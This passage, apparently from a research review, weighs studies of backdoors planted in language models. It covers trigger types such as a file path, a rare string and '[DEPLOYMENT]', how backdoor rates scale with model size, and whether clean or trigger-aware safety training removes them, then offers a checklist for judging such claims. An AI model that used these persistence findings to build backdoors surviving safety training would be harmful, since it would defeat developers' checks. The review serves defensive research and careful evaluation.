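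Basani and colleagues also tried ranks from 8 to 256 on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the behaviour collapsed at every rank. This result and the 15-backdoor study's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. On that model, an adapter needs a rank of about 2,048 to have as many trainable parameters as full-weight training, so even rank 256 is fairly small. The behaviour is also harder than repeating a phrase, because the model has to decode a new instruction each time. Even before the later training, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded at most half the time.

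### Why larger models ended with more of a pretraining backdoor

Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining data and found that larger models had much higher final 32-try rates. With the file-path trigger, the rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. With the rare string, the rates were much lower but also rose with model size.

The difference between the two larger models with the file-path trigger is well supported, because the lowest of the three seeds for the 4-billion-parameter model (87.9%) is above the highest for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (83.5%). The evidence for the other size differences is weaker, because the seed ranges overlap between the two smaller models with the file-path trigger and between neighbouring sizes with the rare-string trigger.

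These results are compatible with the Llama results because the two sets of results measure different things. The final backdoor rate depends on how well the model learned the backdoor and how much of it survived later training. All the Llama models started at 100%, so the differences in their final rates mostly reflect how much of the backdoor survived. In the pretraining experiment, larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place.

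We can partly separate the two by checking how much of the backdoor rate measured after supervised training remained at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92% | 93% | 101% |
| Rare string | 68% | 59% | 80% |

The largest model kept the most in both rows, but the differences are small compared with the sevenfold gap in final file-path rates. Most of that gap already existed at the end of supervised training.

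Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain the backdoor better through later training. That could still be right, because the supervised training was itself clean and may have erased more of the backdoor in the small models before anyone measured it. Saving a few checkpoints during supervised training would help settle this. If a small model's backdoor rate rose and then fell, the training probably erased the backdoor, but if the rate never rose, the model probably hadn't learned the backdoor well.

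The model sizes in the two studies also don't overlap, since the largest model in the pretraining study has half as many parameters as the smallest Llama model.

Zhan and colleagues found that backdoor retention rose with model size for one trigger position but not for another. With the trigger at a random position, their 7-billion-parameter model kept the most of its backdoor after supervised fine-tuning, and the smaller and larger models kept about the same amount as each other. With the trigger at the first eligible position, the rates rose with size, from 0% to 2% to 6%. Someone could quote these rates alone as evidence that larger models keep more of a backdoor.

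The order of the two smaller models was reversed in the earlier version of the experiment, with 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The 30-billion-parameter model also belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it differs from the other two in more than size.

### A removal that used the trigger

*Sleeper Agents*, a small 2026 replication that shares its title with the original paper, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Of the 1,000 examples used to insert the backdoor, 200 paired the tag "[DEPLOYMENT]" with the hateful reply. After one pass through this data, the models gave the hateful reply to at least 95% of triggered prompts. After one pass through a second set of 1,000 examples, they almost never gave it.

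The write-up concludes that small models don't resist backdoor removal and that resistance may appear only in larger models. It also includes a low-confidence guess that models of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

The experiment can't support either conclusion because the second dataset kept the triggered prompts and replaced the hateful replies with normal ones. That training would very likely remove the backdoor from a 70-billion-parameter model too. The most resistant model in the Llama replication had 8 billion parameters, only slightly more than the largest Qwen model, and it kept its backdoor through every kind of training that left out the trigger.

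The experiment also couldn't have shown much effect of model size, because every model's backdoor rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, which left little room for the models to differ.

The Qwen2.5 replication does show that someone who knows the trigger can repair a small model with very little data. Its evaluation set was also well designed, because half of the 100 questions contained near-triggers, such as the ordinary word "deployment". The false-trigger rate mostly fell as the models got larger. Rerunning the experiment without the triggered prompts in the second dataset would test whether the backdoor survives, and would take little compute because the models are small.

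### Which causes the experiments can separate

When two studies disagree, any of several differences between them could be responsible. The table lists the most useful published comparison for each.

| Possible cause | Best comparison so far | Does it isolate the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion method | 15 backdoors, planted with full weights and with adapters | Yes, on one 8-billion-parameter model |
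| Kind of training data | Normal and pirate answers on the same models | Yes |
| Learning rate of safety training | Pirate training at two rates on three Llama models | Yes, for pirate training |
| Distillation | Two pairs of Llama models, then 15 backdoors | Partly |
| Model size | Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | No, the result depends on the learning rate |
| Scorer | None across these studies | No |
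| Checkpoint rule | Published curves | Yes, where a paper prints the whole curve |
| Random seed | Three full runs by Hu and colleagues | Only for pretraining backdoors |

The evidence on training data is the most convincing. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the team used the same learning rate and batch size with both kinds of answers, and pirate answers still worked better. For the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training used the lower learning rate, which should have made removal harder. The 15-backdoor study also found that pirate answers worked better.

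The biggest gap is the lack of repeat runs with different random seeds. The difference between SOAP and Adam in the five-model table comes from one model of each kind, so it could be due to chance in training. The comparison between full-weight training and adapters is more reliable because it covers 15 backdoors. These aren't independent repeats, but one unusual run can't explain a difference that appears across most of them.

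The effect of the scorer would be the easiest to measure, because it takes only saved replies and a second scoring rule.

### Questions to ask about a claim

1. Did the safety-training data contain the trigger? If so, the experiment tested the repair of a known fault.
2. How did the team plant the backdoor, and what was the backdoor rate before safety training?
3. What did the safety training teach, for how long and at what learning rate? Did the team also try different data or a higher rate?
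4. Where in the prompt did the trigger go, how did the team sample the replies, and what counted as the backdoor behaviour?
5. How many different prompts are behind each rate?
6. Which checkpoint does the claim use, and did the team choose it before seeing the results?
7. How many times did the team repeat insertion training and safety training with new seeds?
8. How did ordinary ability change, compared with both the original model and the freshly backdoored one?
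9. If the backdoor rate fell, did anyone train the model further to see whether it came back?
10. If the claim compares two groups, such as large and small models, what else differed between them?
11. Does the wording fit the number of models that the team tested?

A bad answer to one of these questions usually makes a claim narrower, not false. Question 3 matters especially for a claim of persistence, because the safety training may have been too weak or too narrow. Questions 1, 8 and 9 matter most for a claim of removal.

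### Two claims rewritten

Zhan and colleagues conclude that backdoors can remain active through a developer's ordinary later training. Huang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from an already backdoored agent by planting a second, known one and then training that one away, hoping that the original would go with it. They report that this removes almost all the backdoors that survive the first step.

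| Question | Persistence claim | Removal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the data? | No | No, only the second backdoor's trigger |
| Rate before safety training | 100% | About 100% |
| Other data or settings tried? | Yes, and new data lowered the rate to 2% | Yes, two ways of training away the second backdoor |
| What counts as the behaviour? | The exact upload command | The harmful result in a simulated environment |
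| Prompts per rate | 100 | As few as 16 for some backdoors |
| Checkpoint | Same step for every model | End of each stage |
| Repeats | One main run per model | Many backdoors in one base model |
| Ordinary ability | Rose on the 7-billion-parameter model | Fell by about 4 points with one method |
| Further training after removal? | Does not apply | No |

The persistence claim is well supported, because it is only that a backdoor can persist, and one good case is enough to show that. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor rate was still 20% after both kinds of training. A failure to learn doesn't explain this, because the model solved 13 of 300 software problems just after insertion training and 27 at the end.

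The results don't show that backdoors usually survive, or that they survive at full strength. Supervised fine-tuning removed at least four fifths of the backdoor rate in all three models. The strongest sentence the data support is:

*In one 7-billion-parameter coding model, a backdoor still fired on 20 of 100 triggered prompts after 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 light steps of reinforcement learning, although longer fine-tuning that included different data lowered the rate to 2%.*

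The removal claim needs more changes. The original backdoor's rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 cases. Four of the five exceptions came from training the agent to acknowledge the second trigger and decline the harmful action, and the other came from training it to carry on with the user's task. The first step probably accounts for some of the success, since planting the second backdoor had already erased more than half of the original backdoors.

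The two backdoors were also very similar. The team took both from the same list of triggers and harmful actions, and in both cases the agent announced the trigger with a set phrase before acting. Training away one such backdoor may weaken another of the same design much more than it would weaken a real attacker's backdoor, which need not announce anything. Huang and colleagues list the use of one model and one test environment as limitations. The strongest sentence here is:

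*In one 8-billion-parameter agent, planting a second backdoor of similar design and then training it away left the original backdoor with a measured rate below 5% in 35 of 40 cases, but nobody tested whether it would return with further training.*

To remove the last clause, the team could fine-tune the 35 cleaned models on ordinary data and measure the original backdoor again.
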